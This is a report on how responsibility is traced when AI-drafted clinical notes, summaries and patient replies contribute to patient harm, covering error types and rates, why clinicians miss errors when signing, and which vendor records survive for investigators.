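# Attributing responsibility when an AI-drafted clinical document contributes to patient harm

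## What AI-drafted clinical documents are and what attribution means

AI-drafted clinical documents are medical texts first written by a generative AI model, software that composes text by predicting likely continuations. A clinician reads the text, may edit it, and signs it into the patient's chart. In this report, an "AI draft" is the text as the model produced it, and the "signed record" is the text in the chart after a clinician has approved it.

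A wrong or incomplete clinical document sometimes contributes to patient harm. Harm that results from care rather than from the underlying illness is called an adverse event. Attribution means stating which people, organizations and systems contributed to the event, and how. It is broader than liability, which is the legal duty to compensate.

An invented case shows why responsibility is hard to attribute. A woman with an irregular heartbeat tells her family doctor that she has stopped taking her blood thinner. The AI-drafted note omits this and lists the drug as current, and the doctor signs it. A month later, she is in hospital after a fall. The doctor there reads the note, assumes she is still taking the drug, and does not ask her about it. She then has a stroke.

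### The documents

Five kinds of document account for most of this drafting.

| Document | What the model usually works from | Who relies on it next |
|---|---|---|
| Visit note: an account of one consultation | Speech from the consultation | The same clinician at the next visit, colleagues, billing staff |
| Discharge summary: an account of a hospital stay and the plan after it | Notes, test results and orders from the stay | The family doctor or clinic that takes over |
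| Referral letter: a request that another clinician see the patient | The consultation, the chart, or both | The specialist |
| Chart summary: a digest of the existing record | Earlier notes, letters and results | A clinician preparing to see the patient |
| Reply to a patient | The patient's message and parts of the chart | The patient |

The product clinicians know best is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026), which followed a pilot in the English Midlands, describes scribes that also produce patient letters, referrals and discharge letters. One recording can therefore be used for several documents, and a mistake in the transcript can appear in all of them.

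Patient replies and chart summaries differ from the other documents in the table. A patient who receives a reply has no chart to compare it with and may act on it the same evening. A clinician may read a chart summary and form a view of the case without signing anything, so the text that shaped the decision may never become part of the signed record.

### From consultation to signed record

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review for clinicians, explains in plain terms how an AI scribe works. A phone, tablet or laptop picks up voices and any other audible sound in the room, and turns the sound into numbers by measuring the signal thousands of times a second. Some products store the result as a recording, while others process it in real time. The system does not capture a patient's nod or a finding that the doctor sees but does not say aloud.

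Speech recognition software then converts the sound into a transcript. More than one wording may fit the same audio, especially if people interrupt each other or use specialist terms, and the software selects a probable one. It may also group the speech by speaker and label each speaker as clinician, patient or someone else. A wrong label can change the meaning of correctly transcribed words, for example by making a doctor's question appear to be something the patient reported.

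The language model receives the transcript and formatting instructions, and builds the note piece by piece. The result is a draft shaped by the transcript, the instructions and statistical patterns from large bodies of other text, and Kuhn objects to calling it a summary of the visit. Each stage works only on the output of the stage before it. The model has no access to the consultation itself, so it cannot check what the woman said about her blood thinner.

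Some software drafts documents from chart data instead of the transcript that a scribe uses. The software gathers entries from the patient's record, such as earlier notes, laboratory results and medication lists, and passes them to a model with an instruction to write a discharge summary or a reply. Some of those entries may themselves have begun as AI drafts, so an error in a note that a clinician signed in March can become source material for a draft in June and be treated as established fact.

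UTHealth Houston's *Introducing – The AI Scribe*, a guide from a Texas medical school, sets out a workflow that starts with the patient's consent and continues through capture, drafting and review. The clinician has to read the whole note, correct it, remove anything the model invented, and attest to its accuracy. The record system then locks the note and keeps an audit trail. Clinicians vary in how closely they follow this recommended workflow.

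How the text gets into the chart also varies. In the English pilot, Cresswell and colleagues saw one scribe that ran inside the electronic health record and another that ran on a mobile phone, from which clinicians copied and pasted the text into the record. Many clinicians were already using stand-alone tools informally in this way when the pilot began. Pasted text may carry no mark of where it came from, which matters most after an adverse event.

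Once the document is signed, it can affect the decisions of people who were not in the room. Unutzer, in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, a law journal blog post, points out that the danger grows when patients see a succession of different clinicians, because each relies heavily on what the last one wrote. The hospital doctor in the invented case had only the note and could not draw on any memory of the conversation, as the family doctor might have.

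### How many clinicians use them

Estimates of use depend heavily on what the surveyor counts. The American Medical Association (AMA) put a list of 17 uses of AI to US physicians in January and February 2026, and 1,342 of them answered. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* gives these shares for the uses that involve drafting:

| Use of AI in the physician's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
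|---|---|---|
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' portal messages | 9% | 19% |

The categories overlap, so their percentages can't be added together. Chart summaries and replies to patients, which AI drafts from text rather than audio, have grown fastest. The survey's headline figure of 81% is much less useful here. It combines the 72% of physicians who use AI for at least one of the 17 purposes with the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The most common single purpose, at 39%, was summarizing medical research and standards of care, which is not drafting for the chart. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Doximity survey in which more than half of physicians use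 AI daily, but that figure likewise covers searching the literature as well as paperwork.

Institutions report higher adoption rates than individual doctors do. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* describes a 2026 survey of US health systems, in which 68% had adopted AI for clinical note-taking and 36% for drafting replies to patients' texts. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study from Emory University, covers the 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records. By June 2025, 62.6% of them had adopted an AI scribe. Three products made up more than 80% of the installations, so a fault in any one could affect many hospitals. After adjustment for size, workload and finances, the adoption rate was about 70% among nonprofit hospitals and 29% among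 for-profit ones.

The Emory researchers counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a scribe or was installing one. A hospital where six doctors are trying the software therefore counts the same as one where everyone uses it, which probably explains much of the gap between the institutional figures and the AMA's. The Cleveland Clinic's account of its own rollout, *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, distinguishes adoption from the share of eligible visits in which clinicians use the tool, and links some of the benefits to that share.

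Adoption was lower in British general practice at the last survey. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that in August 2025, 14% of 1,003 general practitioners surveyed online were using AI scribes. Another 39% intended to start soon, so the 14% figure is likely out of date.

These surveys all count doctors or institutions rather than documents, so they don't show how many signed notes began as AI drafts. Without that number, nobody can calculate a rate of harm. The number of harms is also unknown. In *AI Scribes in Health Care*, Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025) repeat Gellert's 2023 observation that nobody systematically collects data on how far clinical errors or bad outcomes are attributable to medical scribes. Adoption has grown considerably since 2023.

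### Three questions about the same event

After the stroke, people will want to know what caused it, what can be learned from it, and who must pay. In conversation, people tend to merge these into one question about who was responsible, but each needs different evidence, and an answer to one can be wrong for another.

Judging whether the error caused the harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened had the note been right. Perhaps the hospital doctor would have restarted the drug, or perhaps the fall was a reason to keep her off it and the stroke would have happened anyway. Usually several things contribute. In this case, the model omitted the remark, the family doctor signed without noticing, the clinic's schedule may have left two minutes for checking, and the hospital doctor did not ask the patient what she was taking. Each of these is a possible contributing factor,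 meaning a condition or act that made the harm more likely, whether or not anyone was at fault.

Learning does not depend on harm. Suppose a pharmacist had noticed that the woman was no longer collecting her prescriptions and had rung the ward in time. That would have been a near miss, an error that could have harmed a patient but was caught or had no effect, and people could have learned the same lesson from it. They need to know whether the fault will recur, for example because this product tends to omit what patients say about stopping a medicine, or because this clinic's doctors routinely sign at the end of a long day. A single case can raise suspicion of such a pattern but is seldom enough to confirm it or rule it out.

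Payment is the narrowest of the three. A malpractice claim in the US generally requires a breach of the physician's duty of care that caused the patient a legally recognized injury. Unutzer considers the risk of liability from any one AI-drafted note to be low, since the model has to make a significant error, the physician has to miss it, the note has to fall below the accepted standard, and harm has to follow. A low risk of liability is much weaker evidence of safety, because a careful doctor can overlook a plausible omission and sign a note that helps to injure someone without being liable.

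Confusing who is accountable for a note with what caused its error does the most damage when people treat "the doctor signed it" as an explanation. The signature may well settle who is accountable, but it doesn't explain how the error arose or show whether the same software is making it in other clinics. It is also a mistake to assume that the person who signed is no longer accountable once investigators trace the error to the model.

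Three formal processes can leave a record of the event. A hospital review examines how care went wrong so that staff can prevent it from happening again. A device report notifies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medical device malfunctioned, or may have caused or contributed to harm, so that the agency can identify dangerous products. A malpractice claim is used to decide whether an injured patient should be compensated for substandard care. An event may go through all, some or none of these processes, and none of them starts with the question of who wrote a particular sentence.

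### What a signature certifies

In the US, much of the meaning of a signature on a chart comes from the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. These rules apply to most hospitals. The regulation on hospital records, *42 CFR 482.24*, requires entries to be legible, complete, dated, timed, and authenticated by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service.

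The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) explained authentication to hospital inspectors in *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009). Signers must take a specific action to verify that the entry is accurate and that they either wrote it or are responsible for it. A doctor can therefore sign an entry written entirely by someone or something else if they accept responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, a clinician cannot authenticate an entry before it is available to read, and a hospital cannot treat a clinician's failure to respond by a deadline as approval.

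The rules for reviewing Medicare claims take the same approach. Under CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), a scribe who helps with a note need not sign or date it, and the treating clinician's signature affirms that the note "adequately documents the care provided". CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), a fact sheet for clinicians, adds that they need not document who transcribed an entry. CMS wrote this guidance with human scribes in mind but later revised the fact sheet, and its *MLN Connects Newsletter for September 4, 2025* lists artificial intelligence among the additions. According to LeadingAge's summary, *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a clinician must sign to authenticate a record that AI or dictation software has transcribed. A generative model also selects and composes content, so "transcribed" understates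 what it does.

This arrangement makes sense for billing, because Medicare wants to know that the care took place and that an identifiable clinician vouches for the record. UTHealth Houston tells its clinicians that the AI scribe is essentially "invisible to the payers". But it also means that anyone who has only the signed record can't see that an AI scribe was used.

In the invented case, the note signed by the family doctor lists the blood thinner as current. The microphone may have missed the patient's remark, or the model may have left it out of the draft even though it was in the transcript. The doctor may also have deleted it from the draft, by accident or because she thought the patient was confused, or she may have typed the medication line herself. The signed record would look the same in all four cases, though the first two point towards the software and the last two towards the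 doctor.

When someone amends the documentation later, CMS expects the date and author of the correction to be identifiable. Its signature policy sets no similar expectation for changes a clinician makes to the AI draft before signing. Any evidence that could distinguish the four histories is outside the signed text, in the audio, transcript, draft and edit log, if the software vendor or the hospital has kept them.

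## How errors enter a draft and get past the clinician who signs it

A signed record does not show where an error began, but the type of error often narrows down the possible sources. The type also affects how easily a clinician can spot the error.

### Types of error

*Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating errors in what goes into a system from errors in what comes out. It divides the output errors into four classes, which *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) defines in a test of two AI scribes. An omission leaves out key information. An addition puts in something inappropriate or irrelevant. Wrong output is incorrect, as when a draft linked a contrast agent to the wrong test. Irrelevant or misplaced text is technically correct but unsuitable in its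 clinical context.

These classes are broad. An addition may be a trivial remark that someone really made, whereas a fabrication, often called a hallucination, has no basis in the encounter or the chart. Wrong output includes statements attributed to the wrong speaker. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) also found a draft that presented a treatment as given although the clinician had retracted it, and they couldn't place this error in any published class.

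The wrong-speaker example below comes from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Fox and colleagues. The last column is inferred from how scribes work, since neither team traced each error through the software.

| Error | Example | Where it can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The clinician tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, and the note contains no diagnosis | Microphone, speech recognition or language model |
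| Fabrication | The note of a telephone consultation describes a physical examination | Language model |
| Wrong content | The note gives half the prescribed dose of paracetamol | Speech recognition or language model |
| Wrong speaker | The note attributes the clinician's comment about a side effect to the patient | Speaker labels or language model |
| Retracted plan recorded as done | The clinician rejects a thumb splint in favor of a wrist brace, and the note records the thumb splint as applied | Language model |

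The way a product received the consultation sometimes shows whether misheard speech caused an error. Fox and colleagues gave one product a written transcript and played audio to two others. In one case, the clinician said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm" (a spica is a type of splint). The product given the transcript still recorded the spica as applied, so misheard speech can't explain its error.

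The source of other errors is unclear. A product working from audio turned Cetraben, a skin moisturizer, into cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth. Its speech recognition may have misheard the name, or its language model may have replaced an unfamiliar word with a more common one. Only the product's own transcript could show which happened.

Some recognition errors are easier to spot. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, report that the scribe they used at an Amsterdam hospital turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". It also drafted the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after a patient talked about a history of cancer.

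An error can also enter before the software starts drafting. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes a test of two AI scribes on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreter mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. Ten of the mistakes were in the interpreter's rendering of the patient's words, and one scribe repeated 8 of these while the other repeated all 10. Such a draft can match what the interpreter said, so an investigator who checked it only against the interpreter's words would miss the error.

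### How often drafts contain errors

Biro and colleagues made scripts from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher playing the patient and a medical resident playing the physician read each script aloud to two commercial scribes, and the residents then searched the 44 drafts for errors. They found 127 errors in 31 of the drafts. The mix of errors differed between the two products, even though the scripts were identical. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, while irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% of the first product's errors and a quarter of the second's.

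Hose and colleagues also report a scribe test on 11 visits that found 66 errors, 83% of them omissions. Those figures exactly match the results for the first of Biro's two products, and several researchers worked on both papers, so these are probably the same drafts and not independent confirmation. Hose and colleagues add severity ratings, judging 55% of the errors to be of low clinical significance and 45% of moderate significance.

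Taylor and colleagues studied drafts from real visits. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and fabrications in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the software wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation. Two-thirds of the drafts had no reported problem. But 19 drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that the physician thought posed a serious risk if left uncorrected. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

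The physicians in Davis had volunteered to try the scribe, and they rated their own notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. They could not report an omission if they had forgotten the missing fact, so 18% is probably an underestimate. Surveys of users also miss errors that doctors don't notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% of the 141 British general practitioners who used scribes said they found errors often or always, and 14% described the errors as having significant to critical implications. They reported more trouble when several people were in the room, when the history was complex, or when the patient's first language was not English.

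Fox and colleagues compared notes with full transcripts to avoid relying on memory. They ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, then filtered out those it considered unimportant, leaving 5,898. Two AI models from different developers tried to refute each one, and a third settled their disagreements. The 618 remaining findings came from 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%).

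The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another large group was invented names and sexes. The software called one patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. The products had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply a name. The share of notes with an error falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded.

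The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which builds commercial tools for evaluating AI and so has an interest in the conclusion that scribes need careful evaluation. However, the team published its findings, prompts and code so that others can repeat the work. Fox's team also asked two clinicians to check samples without knowing which items the AI reviewers had upheld. A physician who was an author of the study agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. This gives only some reassurance about false alarms, because the two clinicians also accepted all 13 candidates in the samples that the AI reviewers had rejected. They may have been right about those too, or they may have tended to agree that a suspected error was real.

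### How the method of counting changes the rate

Fox and colleagues tested how much their result depended on the standard of review. They compared four ways of judging the 1,295 suspected errors in 115 of the notes.

| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter AI model, told to refute if at all defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient AI model, given the same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
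| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter AI model, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes were identical in all four cases, so a buyer could be told that 28% or 97% of a product's notes contain an error, and either figure would be accurate under its own standard. Neither is the true rate, because there is no agreement on how serious a flaw must be to count as an error. The low figure is closer to the share of notes with factual errors that are hard to dispute, while the high one is closer to the share that a demanding colleague would want to edit.

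The standard of review also affects which error appears most common. Omissions were only 23.1% of the findings in Fox's audit, compared with 54% to 86% in the earlier audits the team collected. Two features of Fox's method lower this share. First, the AI reviewers had to decide whether a missing fact belonged in the note, which is easier to dispute than whether a fabricated fact appears in the transcript. They upheld 6.1% of suspected omissions and 24.6% of suspected fabrications. Second, they accepted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, which explained 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the team re-examined. A hospital doctor who looks only at the medication list would still miss a fact recorded in another section.

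The results are closer when the unit is the same. Fox's team found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, near the 18% that Taylor's physicians reported. The two teams used very different methods, so the agreement could be partly luck.

Error rates look much smaller per sentence than per note. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-linked study in which doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. If such errors fell at random, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower the share of notes affected. Even so, a vendor that advertises a 1.5% error rate and a hospital that finds errors in a quarter of its notes may be describing the same software.

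### Comparison with notes written by people

Clinicians also forget things, mishear them and write down findings they never checked. An error rate for AI drafts is weak evidence about whether AI scribes make records worse until someone applies the same test to human notes.

In the largest comparison of AI scribe products, human clinicians' notes scored higher than the scribes' in all five test cases. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardized primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians. Thirty raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, scored the notes for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization. According to The Hospitalist, the gap was widest in a case of back pain,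 where the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. Background noise and masks widened the gap.

The clinicians in that study were writing up a recording for a test, without the pressures of a real clinic, so their notes were probably better than those a tired doctor writes after a day's work. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a smaller trial that compared AI notes with clinicians' ordinary notes. Across 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same outpatient appointment, the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough but slightly less accurate. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison by Morey and colleagues of an AI scribe product with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. They found similar quality for adults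 and lower AI quality for children.

Quality scores combine errors with matters of style, so they can't show which notes contain more falsehoods. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, asked about fabrication directly. Several of them worked for Suki, the company whose scribe they tested. They had both the scribe and a physician write a note from each of 97 recordings of real visits. Two specialists then judged each pair without knowing which note was the AI's. They found fabricated content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

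The physicians had not attended the visits, and a single physician wrote all the notes for each specialty, so 20% is a poor estimate of how often doctors fabricate in their own records. Fox and colleagues add that finding fabrication in a fifth of physicians' notes may reflect the test as much as the notes. Still, the result gives investigators reason not to treat a false statement in a signed record as proof that the AI wrote it, even when the clinic uses a scribe.

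In their editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue that human and AI errors may also differ in kind. People make mistakes when their attention lapses. Software doesn't get tired, but it may transcribe a word wrongly or add an invented medication with no sign of uncertainty. They also say that burnout and overload already cause errors that scribes might reduce. They consider the overall safety of scribes an open question, and the comparisons so far support that view. The evidence suggests that the software fabricates more than people do, but nobody has shown whether patients come to more or less harm.

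### Why clinicians sign drafts that contain errors

All these rates describe drafts, which clinicians are supposed to correct. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow who led an earlier audit, told The Hospitalist that there was no research on the quality of the edited note that goes into the chart. Fox's audit, published some months later, did not measure it either, so the share of errors that remain in signed notes is unknown.

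Clinicians do catch some errors. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made by speech recognition, an older kind of software that only transcribes. For AI drafts, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 encounters and found that clinicians mostly changed clinical facts such as orders, symptoms and prescriptions, and spent much less effort on style. An edit corrects only that note, and others can't learn from the error unless the clinician also reports it.

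In the Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited. This is weak evidence of careless signing, although critics of scribes cite it as such. The same physicians found nothing wrong with two-thirds of the drafts they rated, and a clinician has no reason to change a correct note, even after reading it closely.

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues gives better evidence of failed review, because the researchers knew where the errors were. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained significant errors: a wrong drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) mistaken for a stomach bug.

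*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, reports that 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the four flawed drafts, and only one dealt with all four. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the flawed drafts without any edits, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. These figures imply that at least a fifth of the physicians edited each flawed draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that the clinician checked the passage that mattered.

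Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts. Biro's team suspected that the 14 sound drafts had made them less vigilant. This would be a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warned of the same danger in its 2025 guidance on scribes, as a commentary in Medical Economics (2026) notes. The simulation can't measure this effect because all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, and some might have missed the ketoacidosis even if they had written the reply themselves.

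Fluent writing makes checking harder. Maxim Topaz, an AI researcher at Columbia University, told the same reporter Anderson spoke to that AI scribes tend to fill gaps with "plausible-sounding language", which can hide what is missing. Meijer and de Jong observe that specialists usually sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and they found this habit unsafe with AI drafts. Experienced doctors have some idea of the mistakes a junior colleague makes, but they don't expect a well-organized cardiology note to contain advice about chemotherapy, so they can miss it.

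Biro and colleagues explain that a clinician can recognize a wrong statement on the page, but has to remember the visit to notice an omission. Remembering gets harder if the clinician sees several more patients before reviewing the notes in a batch. In the invented case, the omission left no visible gap because the doctor saw a familiar drug in its usual place on the list.

This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the companion paper to Fox's audit, points out that physicians in the message simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The comparison is rough because it is based on only four flawed drafts. The task also differed from reviewing a visit note, since someone answering a written message can reread what the patient wrote, while a doctor reviewing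 a note may have only memory to check it against.

*For the record* reviews simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. About two-thirds of the scribe users in the British survey saw at least 26 patients a day. Editing 26 drafts at that rate would take nearly two hours, which would use up much of the time the software is meant to save. If serious errors were as common as in the Davis pilot, they would appear in one or two of those drafts, and the doctor would have to read every draft with equal care to find them.

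Writing a note may have been a safeguard. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro argue that clinicians process information and test their ideas as they write, and ask what happens to this reasoning when software does the writing. They cite a trial of AI-drafted pre-anesthesia assessments, in which experts judged that about one in six would negatively affect clinical decisions. A doctor writing her own note on the woman with the irregular heartbeat would have had to think about what to put under medication, and might have remembered the conversation then.

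Hospitals could ask a second AI model to compare each draft with the transcript. Fox and colleagues report from their companion study that such checkers are fairly good at detecting added or altered content but perform close to chance on missing content. The most sensitive method they tested caught 36.9% of notes with a planted omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. It missed omissions when the same information appeared elsewhere in the note. These checkers also can't detect the omission of information that the transcript lacks.

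## Securing the evidence after an incident

Provenance data are records that show where a passage of text came from. For an AI draft, these records range from the audio of the consultation to the clinician's signature. Vendors hold much of this data outside the patient's chart and often delete it within weeks, so an investigator who waits for a formal review may find only the signed document.

### What to secure first

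The table lists the traces in the rough order in which an investigator is likely to lose them.

| Trace | Who usually holds it | How long it usually lasts | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Vendor | Until the note is final, or up to 90 days | What people said, and whether the transcript is right |
| Transcript | Vendor | Days to 90 days, occasionally years | Whether speech recognition or the language model made the error |
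| Original draft | Vendor, or the health record system if the clinician edits there | Up to 90 days with a vendor, longer in some record systems | Whether the error was present before the clinician edited the text |
| Prompt (the instructions given to the model) | Vendor | Often unstated | Whether an instruction, such as one to keep the note short, led to the error |
| Chart data given to the model | Record system, and sometimes the vendor | The entries last for years, but the selection sent to the model may not | Whether the model invented a statement or copied an old mistake |
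| Model and template version | Vendor, and the hospital for its own templates | Often unstated | Which other notes the same fault could have affected |
| Edit history | Record system or vendor's app | Often years in a record system | What the clinician changed |
| Time between opening and signing | Audit log of the same system | Often years | Whether the clinician had time to read the draft |

Some products leave no audio to secure. EverHealth deletes the recording when the clinician finalizes the note. Nextvisit AI keeps ordinary recordings for 30 days but saves no audio in live transcription mode, according to its page *How Long Is Recorded Audio Stored?*. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days and that UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days. Published figures can conflict. UC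 Davis Health (2025) said that its recordings disappear within 10 days, but its patient page, *Clinical Note-Taking Technology*, gives 30. An investigator therefore has to ask what the deletion setting was on the day of the visit.

Even if a recording exists, the clinic may not be able to play it. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* and *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* both give a 90-day limit for audio and transcripts. The nurses' FAQs add that users can't play recordings back and that only the user can see the transcript, during the workflow. A hospital that wants the recording or transcript after an incident may have to ask Microsoft for it.

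Vendors keep transcripts for different lengths of time. Medscape's scribe deletes visits after 72 hours, according to *How do I delete a recording in Scribe*. Heidi lets each customer choose a period from 1 to 90 days, whereas SigmaMD keeps transcripts as part of the patient record. Commure keeps audio, transcripts and generated text for six years, even if the clinician deletes them from the account. How long an error can be traced could therefore depend on which scribe the clinic uses.

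Hospitals may delete transcripts sooner than their vendors require. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of an article by Goodman and Morgan in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final. Many never receive the audio. Institutions don't usually publish these policies, so Goodman and Morgan relied on conversations with colleagues and in professional networks. Those conversations are reasonable evidence that the practice is common, but not that it is universal. UCLA's 14-day retention period is a counterexample if its clinicians sign notes promptly.

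Whether the original draft survives depends largely on where the clinician edits it. Majid Afshar, a physician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the Oman Observer that the draft stays in the electronic record with the doctor's edits. But CPCMG, a medical group that uses the scribe Abridge, puts only the approved note in the record. If a doctor corrects the draft in a phone app and pastes the result into the chart, the record system never receives the original and has no edits to log.

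Investigators can easily overlook the prompts and chart data the model received. Microsoft describes Dragon Copilot as taking typed or pasted text and written instructions as well as speech, so a complete transcript may be only part of the model's input. If an Athelas customer sets a deletion period, the software deletes such additional context along with the audio. Discharge summaries and replies to patients are drafted from chart data instead of a transcript. The current medication list is a poor substitute for the version the model received, because someone may have corrected it since.

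The lists of retained data that Microsoft and Commure publish don't include the model version, and even Fox's audit of commercial scribes lacks version identifiers. Without a version identifier, a hospital can't tell whether an update introduced the fault or has already removed it. Running the same transcript through the current product only partly helps, because the product may have changed and a generative model can produce different text from the same input. One error-free result therefore doesn't show that the software didn't contribute to the original error.

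Logs tend to outlast the text they describe. Under Insight Health's *Data retention in Aura AI Scribe*, the company destroys notes and transcripts after a period that many customers can set at 30, 60 or 90 days, but keeps audit data without patient information for six years. A log showing that a doctor signed a long note five seconds after opening it is good evidence that nobody read it through. A ten-minute gap is much weaker evidence that the doctor did read it, since the doctor may have been on the phone.

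### What each record adds

In the hypothetical case of the woman who told her doctor she had stopped taking her blood thinner, the range of possible conclusions narrows as the investigator obtains more records.

| Records available | What they contain | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | The drug is current | The record conflicts with the patient's account, and the error could have come from the software or the doctor |
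| Signed record and draft | The draft states that she stopped | The software captured the remark, and the text changed during editing |
| Signed record and draft | The draft has no medication line | The doctor added the line, and the draft had also left out the remark |
| Signed record and draft | The draft lists the drug as current | The error came before the doctor's review, and she did not correct it |
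| Signed record, draft and transcript | The draft lists the drug as current, but the transcript contains the remark | The language model left the remark out |
| Signed record, draft and transcript | The draft lists the drug as current, and the transcript lacks the remark | The microphone or speech recognition missed it, or the patient did not say it |

Investigating the last row further requires the audio. If the remark is audible, speech recognition failed. If it isn't, the investigator has only two people's memories of a conversation more than a month old.

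Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision in the consultation was to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." "Stop" and "continue" sound nothing alike, so the error more likely came from the language model than from speech recognition, but only the transcript could confirm this.

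An investigator sometimes needs the transcript to see that anything went wrong. IPCSG recounts an example in which Goodman and Morgan invented a patient whose back pain is "like fire across the side", hurts to touch and does not worsen with movement. In their example, the AI draft records musculoskeletal back pain and lists physical therapy as the plan. The note is coherent and might pass any review, but it omits the details that could suggest shingles without a rash.

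Some products make it easier to compare the note with the recorded visit. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* describes a feature that lets a user highlight text in the note, see the matching passage in the transcript and play the audio. A user can't highlight something the note omits, so an investigator would have to search the transcript for the blood thinner by name. Neither method works after the vendor has deleted the transcript and audio.

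### The dispute over keeping recordings

Keeping recordings makes it possible to check a note against what was said. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, consider a hospital that destroys the audio to protect privacy and keeps a de-identified transcript. They warn that if nobody validated the transcript first, doctors relying on memory may be unable to find its errors, and false notes could harm patients over time. Mikata Health also cautions customers, in *Data Retention*, that deletion after one day limits the company's ability to troubleshoot.

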